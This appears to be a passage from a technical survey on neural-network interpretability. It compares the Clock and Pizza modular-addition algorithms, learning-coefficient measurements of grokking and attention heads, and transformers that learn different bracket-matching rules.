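Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus p. On a clock face p is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1. Researchers usually choose a prime such as 53 or 59. With p = 59 there are 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, compared with four possible inputs for the XOR networks. Researchers can still check a network on every pair, and many trained networks get them all right, but there are enough pairs for networks to learn recognisably different methods.

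### Two ways to combine points on a circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task and described two algorithms. Both begin by placing the numbers on a circle, with x at the angle 2πkx/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the sequence of numbers wraps around the circle. With p = 12 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 30 degrees apart.

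The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in a transformer, adds the angles. To add 10 and 3, it adds 300 and 90 degrees and gets 390, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, the position of 1. The network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it has to multiply. The coordinates are (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. The new horizontal coordinate is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the new vertical one is (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which puts the new point at 30 degrees.

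The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points, (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30. The midpoint always lies either at half the angle of the sum or directly opposite, and doubling gives the same result either way. The network can do this without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ordinary ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) can compute absolute values.

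For each candidate answer c, the network produces a score, and the highest score wins. Writing w for 2πk/p, the two algorithms give the scores

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is only 0.26 for 10 + 3, and zero for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, whose points are directly opposite each other on the circle. These two sums have the same midpoint, the centre, although their answers are 8 and 10. If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the scores for almost opposite numbers are still small, and noise can easily distort them.

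### The tests that told them apart

A transformer's attention layer mixes information from different positions in proportions that depend on the input, which lets the network multiply. Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one with constant attention, both with p = 59.

The first measure, distance irrelevance, is the average spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. It is low if the difference largely determines the score, as in the Pizza formula. The constant-attention network had a value of 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

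The next test compared how the output changes when each of the two input points is moved slightly. In the Pizza algorithm, moving either point has the same effect because only their sum matters, whereas in the Clock algorithm the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The average similarity of the two effects, called gradient symmetricity, was 99.37% in the constant-attention network and 33.36% in the ordinary one.

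Networks usually keep several circles with different frequencies, and Zhong and colleagues also tested the networks after removing some of them. With one circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for particular values of a − b. With three, it was 91.4%. The ordinary network got everything right with three circles, and its accuracy didn't depend on a − b. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

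The last two tests are interventions, but distance irrelevance uses only the outputs. The two networks give the same answers to all 3,481 sums, but their scores differ, so they compute the same function only if we define the output as the highest-scoring answer.

Many networks were not clear examples of either algorithm. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously and found a fairly sharp boundary between Pizza-like and Clock-like networks. Wider networks needed more attention to become Clock-like. Some networks near the boundary may use one algorithm for certain circles and the other algorithm for the rest. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task placed the numbers on circles. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the paper does not explain these arrangements.

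### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, in which a number's remainders for several small moduli determine its remainder for a large one. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

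A prime modulus has no smaller factors to use in this way, so the proposed algorithm works with approximate versions of these remainder classes. A neuron with frequency k responds to a group of numbers that are neighbours on that frequency's circle. With p = 12 and k = 5, for instance, the neighbours of 0 are 5 and 7. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group, and the answer is the number the groups have in common. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of p is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others. The number of frequencies in their trained networks grew at about this rate.

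McCracken and colleagues also replaced the neurons of trained networks with fitted waves. In the first layer, using one wave in a plus one in b nearly always preserved accuracy. Deeper layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. They acknowledge that the underlying circuits may be very different, and compare them to programs that carry out the same search with different data structures.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the two kinds of network also use equivalent representations. It proves that if first-layer neurons add a wave in a to a wave in b, the inputs to these neurons form one of two shapes. The shape is the disc of midpoints from the Pizza algorithm if the two waves in each neuron are aligned, and a torus, which keeps the two points separate, if the waves are independent. The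 Clock's circle is impossible under these assumptions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In a group of neurons with the same frequency, the points formed a disc, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation.

They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, networks with ordinary and constant attention were 0.03 apart, while both were at least 0.17 from a network that received the two numbers side by side. The older tests still separated the two kinds of attention network to some degree, with distances of 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, although individual networks overlapped on both. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe these distances as small, but that is hard to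 accept for the 0.78, since the other pairs of architectures were between 0.97 and 1.35 apart. They also report that a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks contained a wave in a + b, as a partial Clock would.

Comparing representations gives only indirect evidence about matched interventions, as does Sun and Toneva's score. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a later paper on modular multiplication, still describes Clock and Pizza as alternative algorithms and also cites the unified account.

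### The verdict at each level

The disagreement is partly about which variables to compare. Ideal versions of Clock and Pizza, with an odd p, can both be described by three variables: the point for a, the point for b, and the combined point from which the network reads the answer. Replacing the point for a with the point for a′ changes both networks' answers to a′ + b. Replacing the combined point with the one from another input makes both networks give the answer for that input. At this level of description, Clock and Pizza therefore have the same mechanism under the interventional criterion.

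The Clock and the Pizza differ if one coordinate of the combined point counts as a unit. A worked example, which is not a published result, shows this. Suppose that on the 12-hour clock the base is 10 + 3 and the source is 1 + 0, so both answers are 1. The Clock's combined point is (0.87, 0.5) for both sums, so swapping its horizontal coordinate changes nothing. The Pizza's midpoint is (0.25, 0.07) for the base and (0.93, 0.25) for the source. Inserting the source's horizontal coordinate into the base's midpoint gives (0.93, 0.07), which lies at about 4 degrees. Doubling this angle gives about 8 degrees, which is closer to 0 degrees (hour 0) than to 30 degrees (hour 1), so the Pizza's answer changes from 1 to 0.

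McCracken and colleagues' algorithm is even more abstract. It does not specify the frequencies or how the network combines the points, so it covers Clock and Pizza networks of any frequency.

Some models have a different intermediate variable even at a coarse level. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B handles cyclic quantities such as hours and months by first adding the numbers as ordinary decimal numbers, then converting the total to its place in the cycle. To find the time three hours after 10 o'clock, it computes 13 and then 1. The Clock has no counterpart to this total because its combined point is the same for 13 and 1.

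### Memorising and generalising

Most LLC measurements on modular addition concern grokking, in which a network first memorises its training pairs and only much later, often suddenly, starts to get the held-out pairs right. The memorising and generalising stages give the same answers on the training pairs but different answers elsewhere, so they are easier to tell apart than two mechanisms that both get the whole addition table right.

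In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) compared the learning coefficient of networks that generalise with that of networks trained on a random table of answers, which can only be memorised. Their coefficient counts effective dimensions, which is 2λ in the notation above. For modular addition it was close to 8p, about double the 4p they had calculated for a single circle. For the random table it grew roughly as 0.8p², the number of training pairs, up to a constant offset. At p = 25, 8p is 200 and 0.8p² is 500. The quadratic fit was worse for larger tables, which they attribute to the networks being too small to memorise them.

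At p = 53, the networks had learned between four and seven circles, but their LLC estimates were all within about 10% of each other. Removing circles one at a time would distinguish a network with four from one with seven, so this intervention can reveal a structural difference that the LLC barely reflects.

The LLC estimates also changed during training, following the loss on held-out pairs even though Panickssery and Vaintrob used only training pairs to compute them. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern over 100 training runs at p = 53. While training accuracy stayed almost constant, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as the networks began to generalise. An estimate of the loss's total curvature followed the LLC until the end of grokking, but then rose while the LLC continued to fall.

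The training loss may change little while this happens. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks at p = 31 with an update rule that keeps the weights moving at a fixed rate even when the loss is flat. Over one stretch of training, every network got all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, yet held-out accuracy rose from zero to over 90%. The share of hidden activity that depended only on a + b rose from about 2% to 12%. The hidden features improved before the networks' answers did. A new output layer, fitted to the hidden activations on training pairs alone, reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did.

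However, the generalising solution doesn't always have the lower LLC. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) mentions a test on fitting sine waves in which a wide memorising network had a lower LLC than a compact generalising model of a different design. He also trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked, and tried to use the change in free energy, a quantity that combines loss and LLC, to predict how long grokking took. The trend was in the direction he expected, but the fit was weak.

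### Formulas for quadratic networks

Cullen and colleagues also derived the LLC exactly for networks with one hidden layer of K units, each of which squares its input. In a network that has learned features, every unit has 2p incoming weights (one for each possible value of a and of b) and p outgoing ones. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four changes nothing, so each unit contributes 3p − 1 directions that matter. Under the assumption that the solution is otherwise typical, this gives

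λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

The analysis of memorising assumes that the hidden weights stay at their random starting values and only the output weights learn. Under this assumption, λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, provided K is above 2p − 1 and far below p².

These formulas don't by themselves explain a fall in the LLC during grokking. With p = 53 and K = 200, they give the generalising (feature-learning) solution a higher LLC, 15,800, than the memorising solution, whose value is between 2,782.5 and 5,300. One reason is that the memorising formula excludes the hidden weights, so the two values describe models in which different weights can change. Cullen and colleagues note that λ would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer distinct units, but in this example it would have to use 67 or fewer of its 200 units for λ to fall below 5,300. The evidence that the LLC falls comes from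 estimates made during training.

Measurements of how the LLC changes with width also differ. Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, as their formula predicts. In Panickssery and Vaintrob's networks, which used a different nonlinear function, the LLC grew much more slowly than network size. The relationship between LLC and width in one design may therefore not hold in another, even on the same task.

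### Clock and Pizza side by side

No published study appears to have measured the LLCs of Clock and Pizza solutions side by side.

If the LLCs differed in a fair comparison, the geometric criterion would separate two methods that give the same answers. Equal LLCs would fit the view that the two methods are one algorithm but wouldn't establish it, since the keeper and the eraser also have equal LLCs.

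A fair comparison would need both solutions in the same architecture. The clearest examples come from networks with ordinary and constant attention, so a difference between them could be due to the attention weights. Networks near the boundary that Zhong and colleagues found would be better, because both solutions occur there at the same attention strength and width. The choice of loss also matters, because Pizza scores are low for numbers nearly opposite each other on the clock face. The two solutions can therefore have different losses even when all their answers are right. The behavioural loss would put each solution at its own minimum.

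### Changing the frequency

No measurement is necessary for two solutions that differ only in frequency. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) points out that every frequency that shares no factor with p gives a valid circle, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network learns.

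Suppose a network adds modulo 7 with frequency 1. Multiplying every number by 3 keeps a sum correct modulo 7, so 1 + 5 = 6 becomes 3 + 1 = 4. We can therefore build a second network by giving each number x the input and output weights that the first network uses for 3x. The second network's circle has frequency 3, and its score for answer c on 1 + 5 is the first network's score for 3c on 3 + 1.

This rearrangement only permutes the parameters. If the data contain all 49 pairs equally often, it also leaves the average loss unchanged, because each pair still counts equally. The permutation therefore maps the germ at one solution to the germ at the other, as the hidden-basis symmetry does in the linear networks, so the LLCs are equal. Their estimates should also agree on average, because permuting the weights doesn't change the sampler's noise or its pull towards the starting point.

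The argument requires separate weights for each number. If the numbers entered the network as binary digits, multiplying them by 3 would not correspond to a permutation of the weights. The argument also requires a symmetric dataset. If the training set contained only some of the pairs, it might include 1 + 5 but not 3 + 1, and the training losses around the two networks could then have different shapes.

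For a network with several circles, the multiplication scales every frequency by the same factor. Multiplying by 3 turns frequencies 1 and 2 into 3 and 6. When p is 59, no multiplication turns 1 and 2 into 3 and 5, so the symmetry gives no reason to expect networks with those two pairs of frequencies to have equal LLCs.

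## Attention heads in a two-layer language model

The LLC of a whole network trained on modular addition hardly changed with the number of circles the network had learned. Researchers get more detail by measuring the geometry of one part at a time. The strongest evidence that this geometry reflects the parts of a mechanism comes from a small language model. A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Most of the comparisons are between parts of a single network, to test whether parts with similar geometry do the same job.

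### The model and its induction circuit

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied a transformer with about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. Most transformers also contain layers of ordinary neurons, but this one has only attention layers. It has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and was trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a collection of web pages, code, scientific papers, legal opinions and other text.

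An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it calculates how much attention to give every position up to that point, then copies a weighted mixture of the information stored there. The heads in a layer run in parallel with separate weights, and the network adds up their outputs. Wang and colleagues number layers and heads from zero, so 1:6 is head 6 of layer 1, the second layer.

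The induction circuit continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Marta Quill" and, a page later, "Marta" again. At the position of "Quill", a previous-token head in layer 0 attends to the preceding token, "Marta", and records it. At the second "Marta", an induction head in layer 1 uses that record to attend to the position of "Quill" and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next. The circuit needs both heads, and it can work for a name that never occurred in the training data.

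In this model, 0:1 and 0:4 are previous-token heads, and 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads. Head 0:5 attends almost entirely to the current token. The other 11 are multigram heads, which mainly help predict common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps, such as "Chamber of Commerce" or "neither … nor".

### The refined LLC

The weight-refined LLC of a head is the LLC of a model in which only that head's weights can change. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on some chosen data, such as computer code, instead of the training distribution. Researchers can combine the two. For a component C and data q, let V(ε) be the volume of settings of C's weights, near the trained ones, whose loss on q is within ε of the trained loss. Then

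λ(C, q) = −lim log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)] as ε → 0.

As with the ordinary LLC, this is the number of extra bits needed when the permitted loss gap halves.

Refined LLCs are computed with the other weights frozen, so they don't measure trade-offs between heads and don't add up to the LLC of the whole. Suppose two heads have one weight each, u and v, both trained weights are 0, and the loss gap is (u+v)². With v frozen, the gap is u², so the first head has a refined LLC of 1/2, and by symmetry so does the second. But the LLC of the two heads together is also 1/2, because a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other. Refined LLCs also depend on how the researcher divides the network into components, much as interventions depend on the choice of units.

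Wang and colleagues estimated each head's refined LLC with the usual sampler, varying only that head's weights. They don't guarantee that the values are accurate, but they think the estimates probably rank the heads correctly.

### Grouping heads by their curves

Wang and colleagues estimated each head's refined LLC at many points in training, which gave a curve for every head. They clustered the curves with four standard algorithms and compared the resulting groups with the heads' roles.

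Wang and colleagues established the heads' roles by other means. They identified previous-token and induction heads by their high scores for attending to the relevant position. They also mean-ablated every head, replacing its output with its average over the dataset. For each head, they collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most and checked whether each token, together with the head's attention, fitted a template for induction, matching brackets or some other multigram. For head 1:5, 98% of these tokens completed a pair such as brackets or quotation marks. The results for other heads were less clear, and the researchers also sorted examples by hand.

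The curves matched these roles well. When set to find three groups in layer 1, all four algorithms put the two induction heads in a group of their own. In layer 0, two of the algorithms produced exactly the expected three groups: the previous-token heads, the current-token head and the multigram heads. The other two put the current-token head with the previous-token heads and split the multigram heads. Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by looking at the results, so the exact match depended partly on that choice.

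Among the multigram heads in each layer, the number of multigrams a head had memorised accounted for about 80% of the variation in its final refined LLC, although one layer has only five such heads and the other only six. The induction heads had low final values, which fits the idea that a short general rule takes less information to specify than a long list of phrases.

Three more training runs gave similar curves. In all of them, groups fitted to the first run correctly isolated the induction heads in layer 1. But in one run, no number of groups separated the current-token head from the multigram heads.

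The trace of the Hessian, a simpler measure based only on curvature at the trained parameters, was less successful. It partly separated the heads, but its curve for induction head 1:6 could plausibly be grouped with the multigram heads' curves.

The geometric criterion concerns only the loss around the trained parameters, whereas each curve also contains the head's history during training. Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads without this history. Two networks with the same trained weights would have different curves if they had reached those weights by different routes.

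On code from GitHub, the refined LLC was lower than on the Pile for the multigram heads and higher for the induction heads. Wang and colleagues had predicted this because code repeats names and syntax but contains fewer ordinary phrases. The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had almost the same value on the Pile at the end of training, but 1:6 had a clearly higher value on code, which suggested that it specialises in patterns common in code. Mean ablation supported this. Ablating 1:6 did the most harm to predictions on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters, while the sequences most affected by ablating 1:7 were more like ordinary language.

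In Pythia-70M, a larger language model, comparing code with the Pile also picked out the previous-token head and all but one of the induction heads.

### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues also used a refined LLC to find a circuit they had not known about. They trained a one-layer transformer, which can predict only fairly simple multigrams, and used its predictions as the data for refined LLCs of the two-layer model. A head's refined LLC then reflects how much information the head holds about patterns that a one-layer model can predict.

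These values followed the ordinary refined LLCs early in training and began to diverge from them at around step 6,500. Relative to the ordinary values, they fell furthest for ten heads, the layer 0 heads and the induction heads. Half of these heads were taking on new roles in the induction circuit, which explained the fall in their values. The fall was more surprising for the other half, the layer 0 multigram heads, because ablation indicated that they continued to predict multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads were moving from predicting simple multigrams to supplying information to the multigram heads in layer 1.

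They tested this in three ways:

- Mean ablation showed that head 0:7 had changed roles. At step 8,500, removing it harmed words such as "transformation". By the end of training, it harmed many of the same closing brackets and quotation marks as removing 1:5.
- Path patching isolated one route through the network. Wang and colleagues ablated the layer 0 multigram heads, saved the resulting output of 1:5, and inserted only that output into a normal run. On text with brackets nested inside quotation marks or the reverse, the loss rose, and this effect appeared at the stage of training they had predicted. For unnested brackets, the effect was small by the end.
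- Composition scores, calculated from the weights, measure how strongly a later head can read what an earlier head writes. The scores between the two sets of multigram heads rose together while the induction circuit was forming.

Wang and colleagues call this coordination between the layers the multigram circuit. They used the geometry to decide which heads to investigate and when. Their causal evidence comes from path patching and covers only the connection to 1:5.

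### Susceptibilities

A refined LLC gives one number for each head and dataset. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure instead how each head responds to each token. For a component C and a token y that follows a context x, the susceptibility is

χ(C; x, y) = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L].

Here L is the average loss over the data, and ℓ_xy is the loss on token y after x, the negative log of the probability the model gives it. φ_C is the rise in L when only C's weights move. Cov is the covariance of φ_C and ℓ_xy − L across nearby low-loss parameters. Baker and colleagues prove that it equals, up to a constant factor, the rate at which the average of φ_C changes when the data include slightly more examples of y after x. Since the refined LLC estimate is a multiple of that average, a susceptibility is roughly a rate of change of the refined LLC.

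Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average and interpret a negative value as "expression", meaning that the head helps to predict the token. In that case, weight changes in the head that increase the overall loss also tend to make the token less probable. A positive value suggests "suppression", meaning that the head favours some other continuation or lowers the token's probability.

A worked example, which is not a published result, shows how per-token susceptibilities can distinguish two heads with the same refined LLC. Suppose the heads have one weight each, u and v, both trained to 0, and the data consist of two equally common tokens. Moving the weights raises the loss on token 1 by u² and on token 2 by v². The average loss gap is (u² + v²)/2, so both heads have a refined LLC of 1/2. But moving u raises the loss on token 1 by more than the average and on token 2 by less, so the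 first head's susceptibility is negative for token 1 and positive for token 2. The second head's susceptibilities have the opposite signs.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account of the list of all the heads' susceptibilities for one token. It decomposes the statistics of text into modes, which are patterns that link types of context to types of continuation. Each list is a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes, minus a constant. The weights depend only on the text, so two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar lists.

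The converse doesn't hold. Two tokens can also have similar lists because the model never learned the pattern that distinguishes them. A model with 16 heads gives only 16 numbers per token, far fewer than there are modes, so different mixtures of modes can produce the same list.

### Heads and tokens that respond alike

Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the same two-layer model, using 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets. They applied principal component analysis to each layer separately to find the directions along which the data varied most. The first component was nearly uniform across heads and seemed to reflect how the model divides text into words.

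The second component separated the induction circuit from the other heads. The two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the two induction heads had positive values on it, and the other 11 heads had negative ones. This held in all four training runs examined. On the data side, the component contrasted word endings with repeated sequences, which the induction circuit expresses and the other heads suppress. A third component was related to the bracket-matching heads, but less clearly.

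The first component explains over 95% of the variation in both layers, while the second explains only 1.83% in layer 0 and 0.39% in layer 1. Almost all the heads in a layer therefore look alike when compared by their raw lists. The grouping appears only after someone chooses to examine a small component separately. A criterion that counts two heads as the same when their lists are "close enough" would have to specify which differences matter.

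The component also groups heads that belong to the same circuit. A previous-token head and an induction head both have positive values for this reason, although they perform different functions in the circuit. Similar values on this component are therefore not evidence that two heads have the same mechanism.

Baker and colleagues also found that susceptibilities correlated very little with the rise in loss after ablation on individual tokens. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. It also means that a susceptibility can't replace the result of an ablation on a particular token. All these estimates depend on the sampler, including how far it moves the parameters, and Baker and colleagues name the sampler's quality as their main limitation.

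Gordon and colleagues studied tokens instead of heads, computing susceptibility lists for 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M. They found 510 clusters of tokens with similar lists. Many clusters reflected a token's function. For example, an opening parenthesis fell into one cluster in a function call such as f(x) and another in a multiple-choice list. The words "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster when they followed a subject.

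Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. A cluster counted as matched if some feature was unusually active on its tokens and mostly inactive on the tokens of a random selection of other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. But the features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, and the comparison measures only the correlation between feature activity and clusters, without intervening on either. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the match rate, because several features can be active on one token while their method puts each token in at most one cluster.

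The clusters persisted to some extent in larger models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, where tokens from the same Pythia-14M cluster still had more similar lists than randomly chosen tokens did. This comparison doesn't require an alignment map. However, these models were all trained on the Pile, so the agreement may mean only that they learned the same patterns, perhaps by different mechanisms.

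### Reweighting the training data

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities to change which circuits form. They scored each token in the training data on the second component, where strongly negative scores go with repeated sequences. They then trained new models of the same design, multiplying the loss on tokens with a score below −2 by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens with a positive score kept a weight of 1, and those in between received an intermediate weight. They trained four models per setting for about 20,000 steps each.

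Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a weight of 0. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and scored higher on attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads showed a similar pattern. As a side effect, the weight of 0 also altered the susceptibilities for parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

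This is causal evidence about training, because changing the tokens that the geometry identified changed the circuit as predicted. But those tokens are largely repeated phrases, and a model that gains nothing from predicting repeats has little pressure to develop a circuit for them. A useful control would apply the same weights to repeated phrases found by a plain text search. If the results were the same, the susceptibilities would have identified the right data but would not have been necessary. The paper's other main experiment changes the data to favour one of two bracket-checking algorithms.

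### From similar geometry to the same mechanism

The evidence that supports each of these results differs in kind:

| Geometric result | What supports it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Curves group the heads by role (Wang and colleagues) | Attention scores; tokens most affected by mean ablation | Attention and intervention |
| Code separates the two induction heads (Wang and colleagues) | Tokens most affected by mean ablation | Intervention |
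| Multigram circuit (Wang and colleagues) | Mean ablation, path patching, composition scores | Intervention and weights |
| Second component picks out the induction circuit (Baker and colleagues) | Roles already assigned to the heads | Mostly attention |
| Token clusters in Pythia-14M (Gordon and colleagues) | Activity of sparse autoencoder features | Correlation |
| Reweighting changes the induction circuit (Wang and Murfet) | Attention scores after retraining | Intervention on the training data |

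Interventions sometimes distinguished heads that had similar curves. Head 0:0 has a curve like those of the other layer 0 multigram heads, but for much of training its ablation scores were far higher and changed differently. Early on, it attended mainly to the spaces in the text. By the end of training, its ablation scores were comparable to the others', and Wang and colleagues conclude that the refined LLC was better at identifying the head's eventual role. However, someone who relied on the curve to compare mechanisms partway through training would have missed a real difference.

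In another case, the two induction heads had almost equal refined LLCs on the Pile at the end of training, but ablating them affected different kinds of text. Measuring the refined LLCs on code separated the heads, but only because Wang and colleagues had chosen a dataset on which the heads differ. In one of the other runs, the curves failed to isolate the current-token head, and the evidence that it is distinct comes from its attention rather than from an intervention.

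To test the interventional criterion directly, a researcher would take two heads with similar geometry, such as the induction heads from two training runs, and give both models the same pairs of base and source texts. The researcher would patch each head's output on the source text into its own model's run on the base text, then check whether the two models' predictions change in the same way. Wang and colleagues came close to this with resampling ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on another text chosen at random. This is an interchange intervention with a random source. They scored each head by the average rise in loss over many texts, and the final ordering of the heads by this score was very close to their ordering by refined LLC. But two heads can raise the average loss equally while affecting different tokens.

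## Bracket classifiers that agree in training and differ afterwards

The attention heads in the previous section belonged to one language model. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers on a single task, examined their attention and intervened on it. The networks give the same answers on the kind of input they were trained on, but many disagree on inputs the training data leave out. Wang and Murfet later measured the loss geometry of some of these networks.

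### Two rules for one training set

The task is to decide whether a string of brackets is well formed. A running count, taken from left to right, adds one for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket. The Nested rule requires the count to end at zero without ever falling below it, while the Equal-Count rule requires only that it end at zero.

| String | Running count | Equal-Count | Nested | In the training data? |
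|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 | True | True | Yes |
| `())())` | 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2 | False | False | Yes |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | True | False | No |

Half of the training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither. The training set leaves out strings with equal counts but wrong nesting, like the last one in the table. A network can therefore classify every training string correctly using either rule, and only its answers on the left-out strings show which rule it follows. Li and colleagues treat Nested as the correct rule, so a network's accuracy on the left-out strings is the share of them that it rejects. A perfect Nested network scores 1 and a perfect Equal-Count network scores 0.

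### How the networks split

Li and colleagues varied the number of layers (one to three), the number of heads, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training), the random starting weights and the order of the data. All 270 networks got at least 99% of new training-type strings right. On 1,000 left-out strings, they behaved very differently:

- 66 networks accepted every string, as Equal-Count requires. Of these, 61 had one layer.
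- 18 networks accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise, which gave them an accuracy of about 0.55.
- 28 networks rejected at least 90% of the strings, but only three rejected all of them.

The other 158 networks fit none of these descriptions, although some were very close to Equal-Count. Li and colleagues found that the networks' outputs form clusters, and concluded that a network either follows a rule or does not. The clusters are real, but most "Nested" networks follow the rule only most of the time.

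The 18 networks that judged strings by the opening bracket can't have used this shortcut in training, because it accepts half of the ill-formed training strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from an early stage of training, and that the networks learned to override it only on strings like those in the training set. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay. The lack of weight decay fits this explanation, because weight decay tends to remove unused circuits.

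No one-layer network learned Nested, and two-layer networks learned it most often. Weight decay pushed networks with one or three layers towards Equal-Count but those with two layers towards Nested, so neither rule is simpler for every design. Chance also mattered, since some networks that differed only in their starting weights, or only in the order of their data, were more than 0.9 apart in accuracy on the left-out strings.

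### An attention pattern that predicts the rule

Li and colleagues next asked whether a network's internal activity on training-type strings could predict its behaviour on the left-out ones. They looked at how much attention each head gives each bracket when the network reaches the end of the string and is about to answer. A bracket is a violation if the running count is below zero at that bracket, like the third bracket of `())(()`. They call a head hierarchical if its attention separates violations from other brackets on at least 80% of the strings that contain both.

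Nearly all hierarchical heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to the violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last bracket is a violation, and otherwise attends more to the other brackets. For example, `())())` ends at −2, so its last bracket is a violation and a sign-matching head attends more to the violations. Every left-out string ends at zero, so on those strings a sign-matching head should attend more to the brackets that are not violations. Of the networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

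A hierarchical head was a good sign that a network followed Nested. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the left-out strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head, so the test missed some networks that followed Nested.

Depth and weight decay also influence which rule a network learns, so Li and colleagues tested whether the heads gave any information about the rule that these settings didn't. They measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen Nested network above a randomly chosen other one, where guessing gives 0.5. When the test networks had the same kinds of settings as networks already examined, predictions from the settings alone scored 0.95 and predictions from the heads scored 0.85. For new combinations of depth and weight decay, the scores fell to 0.54 for the settings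 and 0.73 for the heads.

### Removing the pattern

A head's presence can predict that a network follows a rule even if the head does not help it do so. To test whether the heads helped, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any attention pattern but leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Networks with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer left-out strings, as expected if these heads help to implement Nested. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more, so this more common type of head predicted Nested but worked against it.

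In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues acknowledged that changing all heads at once makes it hard to attribute an effect to any one of them. They later changed one head at a time and found smaller effects in the same directions. Replacing each head's attention with its average pattern gave the same result.

The result depends on which strings are used to classify the heads. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on training-type strings became violation detectors on the left-out strings. The two types had opposite effects when the heads were sorted by their behaviour on the left-out strings, but both tended to support Nested when the heads were sorted by their behaviour on training-type strings. A researcher without the left-out strings would therefore have missed the opposite effects.

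The same researcher would also have learned little from ablations on training-type strings. Removing all attention patterns lowered accuracy on these strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on the left-out strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup circuits that compensate on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones.

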